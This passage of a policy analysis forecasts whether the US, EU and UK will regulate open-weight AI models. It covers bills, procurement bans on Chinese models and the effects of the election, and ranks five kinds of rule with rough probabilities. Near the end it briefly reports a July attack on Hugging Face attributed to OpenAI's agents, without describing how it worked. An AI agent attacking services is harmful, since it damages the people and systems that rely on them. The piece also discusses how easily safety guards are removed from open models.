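The critics have a point about the most capable models. Suppose testers removed a model's guards before testing it, and a bad result stopped its release. An open-weight model could then fail while an equally capable closed one passed, because the closed model's developer could rely on filters and account bans. Strict tests could in effect keep the strongest models closed. Amodei's post doesn't specify what should happen to a model that does badly, so it's unclear whether he wants this. The criticism is much weaker for small models, which he would exempt.

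Both sides of the dispute over such rules have commercial interests, so those interests don't determine whether the rules will be adopted. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, told the New York Times that the dispute was mostly about money and market power.

### What has happened since July

The White House has mostly sided with supporters of open weights. Its voluntary framework for reviewing new models explicitly rules out any reading that would restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Officials left Chinese models to be handled with other tools, such as the Entity List.

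The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, a bill to promote American open models. According to Legis1, the bill is H.R. 10152 and the committee scheduled it for 1 September. The office of its sponsor, Rep. Gabe Evans, says the bill would make the Commerce Department publish a comparison of American open models with those from adversary countries, covering adoption, cost, capabilities and performance. The comparison could help businesses choose an American model, but it wouldn't make that model's safety guards harder to remove.

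On 20 November, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* describes 12 recommendations, including a ban on these models in federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. The ban wouldn't cover ordinary businesses. The government had already barred DeepSeek from federal civilian systems in an order made public in October, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

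The committees also documented how much a wider ban would cost American companies. Uren (2026) reports in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that in August, 60 per cent of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models cost up to 30 times as much per token. The true share is unknown because OpenRouter's customers may not be typical and its records leave out models that companies run on their own machines.

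Uren finds the committees' account of the security risks vague, but praises their proposal to support American alternatives. The proposed national programme would include public computing power, shared facilities for testing models, and lawful access to leading American models for training new ones. If it succeeded, it would reduce dependence on China, but it would also add to the supply of capable models whose guards anyone can remove.

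Political pressure can change companies' behavior even without a new law. Cursor, an American coding company, built one of its models on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Mint reports that Cursor has told the committees it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of the geopolitical risk.

Industry is still lobbying against broader limits. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged legislators to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The group said businesses in many sectors benefit from these models, partly through lower costs.

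### What the November elections changed

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November. According to Lau and colleagues, they will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. From January they can decide which bills get hearings and votes, so legislation on AI safety has a better chance of reaching the floor.

Passing a law will still take Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, four more than the Democrats have. If President Trump vetoed a bill, Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override him. If every member voted and all Democrats agreed, that would take at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

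Winning the votes of four Republican senators seems possible, because Republicans have helped write several AI safety bills. Overriding a veto would be much harder. The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'*, a Reuters interview with Senator Mark Warner, reports that many Republicans are following Trump's lead in resisting federal AI rules. But Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a new president will be in office for most of the last year of the period considered here.

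Democrats don't agree on open weights either. Ro Khanna wants to ban some advanced AI and punish company staff who disable safeguards. But he told Rogin and Frankel that the US has to lead on open-source AI because it can't compete with China using closed models alone. Many Democrats could support testing the most capable models and still oppose a ban on publishing weights.

A new cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus may help safety bills pass. Lau and colleagues report that it already has more than two dozen House members, who plan to help write legislation and respond quickly when AI systems fail. States may act sooner than Congress. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, which makes further laws like California's SB 53 more likely.

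Polls show that voters care about AI, but not whether they support limits on publishing model weights. Crowell & Moring cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also approved more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres. The poll combined AI with data centres, and many people may have been thinking of electricity bills or jobs.

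### Five kinds of rule, ranked

The table ranks the rules from most to least likely. Each percentage is a rough judgement of the chance that a binding rule will be in force throughout the US, the EU or the UK in December 2029. The percentages don't come from a poll or a forecasting model, and a difference of ten points means little.

| Kind of rule | US | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ban on models or tools for abuse imagery | 60% | Already law for AI systems | Already passed, partly in force |
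| 2. Testing and disclosure duties that include open weights | 50%; disclosure already law in some states | Already law | 30% |
| 3. Power to block a particular release | 35% | Already law | 15% |
| 4. General ban on releasing models without safety training | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| 5. Ban on possessing or running such a model | 1% | 1% | 2% |

Bans on tools for making abuse imagery are the most likely, because the evidence of harm is strongest and almost nobody defends the tools. The British government only has to bring its main offence into force. The EU's ban covers AI systems, and legislators may have to widen it to cover a file of model weights. In the US, Warner's SAFE AI Act is one candidate for such a ban. The Take It Down Act of 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, passed the House by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it. That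 vote is encouraging for Warner, but the law punishes people who publish images, and a ban on tools raises harder questions about researchers and general-purpose software.

Testing and disclosure requirements have unusually broad support in the US. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reports that Democratic congressman Sam Liccardo sees agreement between large AI developers and safety advocates on disclosure, transparency and outside audits. Even some supporters of open weights accept testing. The Manhattan Institute proposes that leading companies regularly release capable open-weight models after independent evaluators have checked the risks. In return, the companies would get protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security.

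The American estimate is no higher than 50 per cent because Congress is slow and the parties disagree over state law. Eleven AI bills cleared a House committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. Republicans such as Jay Obernolte wanted a federal law to replace state rules, while Democrats now have less reason to give those rules up. Trump might reject a bill that kept the state rules, and a bill that removed them might not get enough Democratic votes. Open-weight developers could also win an exemption, as they have in the White House's voluntary review.

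These duties already exist in the EU, but it is uncertain how well they will be enforced, especially against Chinese developers. The UK is less likely to create them. The governing Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but no such law exists. UK AISI already tests open-weight models after release without a law requiring it, which gives ministers useful information and may reduce the pressure to legislate. Few developers of leading open-weight models are British, so a British law would depend heavily on foreign companies' cooperation.

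The EU already has the power to block a particular release. It will probably not use this power against an open-weight model by December 2029 (the chance is perhaps 10 per cent), because it has started with requests for information and the most capable models are closed.

American legislators from both parties have proposed a similar power, and the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, supports one. Trump may also be more willing to accept a power controlled by his own officials than new duties on companies. His administration used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models, so it doesn't always object to blocking releases.

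The Next Web reports that about 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse that order, and that Anthropic warned the precedent could stop every leading developer from releasing new models. Anthropic also argued that other models already had the abilities in question. Supporters of open weights make the same argument against limits on published models, so they and the order's opponents could both oppose a blocking bill. In the UK, Parliament would first have to create a system to supervise advanced models, which makes such a power less likely there.

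A general ban on releasing models without safety training is very unlikely because no major participant in the July dispute asked for one. It would stop universities and companies from publishing base models, which other developers need as a starting point. Developers could also comply by adding a little safety training that anyone can remove in minutes, so the benefit would be small compared with the harm. The EU is slightly more likely to pass a ban because it could start from its existing duties for systemic-risk models, but a rule that covered only the most capable models wouldn't be a general ban.

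A ban on possession is the least likely of these rules because it would criminalise researchers and ordinary users, and police could rarely detect a private copy. The UK is the most likely of the three to try one. It has already passed a possession offence for models made to create child abuse images, and it punishes people who, without a reasonable excuse, possess documents useful to terrorists. Parliament might extend these offences to models adapted for making weapons, but banning every model without refusals would be a much bigger step.

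### Rules aimed at China are more likely than a general ban

A wider ban on Chinese models in US federal systems is more likely than anything in the American column of the table. It has about a 70 per cent chance of happening by December 2029, since the DeepSeek order is a precedent and the government can choose its own suppliers without restricting anyone else. A ban on Chinese models in ordinary businesses has closer to a 10 per cent chance.

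Specialists interviewed by CNBC also thought procurement rules more workable than a full ban. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings expected such a ban to meet free-speech objections. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said officials may worry about harming start-ups that rely on Chinese models. Both suggested publishing evidence of security risks and discouraging government contractors from using the models.

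### What would change the estimates

A serious attack that investigators traced to an open-weight model would raise the chance of such rules most. If it killed people or shut down essential services, the chance of a US government power to block releases might rise from 35 to about 60 per cent. The chance in Britain might rise from 15 to about 40 per cent, because a government with a majority in Parliament can legislate quickly. A general ban would also become more plausible, but would probably remain unlikely.

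The July attack on Hugging Face suggests that a single incident may not be enough to bring about such rules. AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* reports that American legislators proposed a compulsory "kill switch" within days, but Congress hadn't passed the requirement by early December. Supporters of open weights could also cite the attack in their favor, because it came from OpenAI's agents and an open-weight model helped the defenders. If a future attacker used a Chinese model, Congress might ban Chinese models and leave equally capable American ones alone.

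Better guards could also make strict rules more likely. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training dangerous knowledge into separate parts of a model, which might make open-weight models safer. If outside testers found that such guards survived expensive attempts to undo them, legislators could require them without stopping most releases. A convincing laboratory trial in which AI helped novices make a virus would also strengthen the case for strict rules.

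Courts could make such rules less likely. If the US Supreme Court ruled that model weights are speech, a general ban would become almost impossible there, and a power to block releases would need strong safeguards. Disclosure requirements would be easier to defend, though developers might challenge those too.

Outlook India reports that Beijing is considering restrictions on overseas access to China's leading models. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best weights, American politicians would have less reason to act against them. Models already released would remain available, and the main dispute in Washington would be over what Meta, OpenAI and other American companies may publish.
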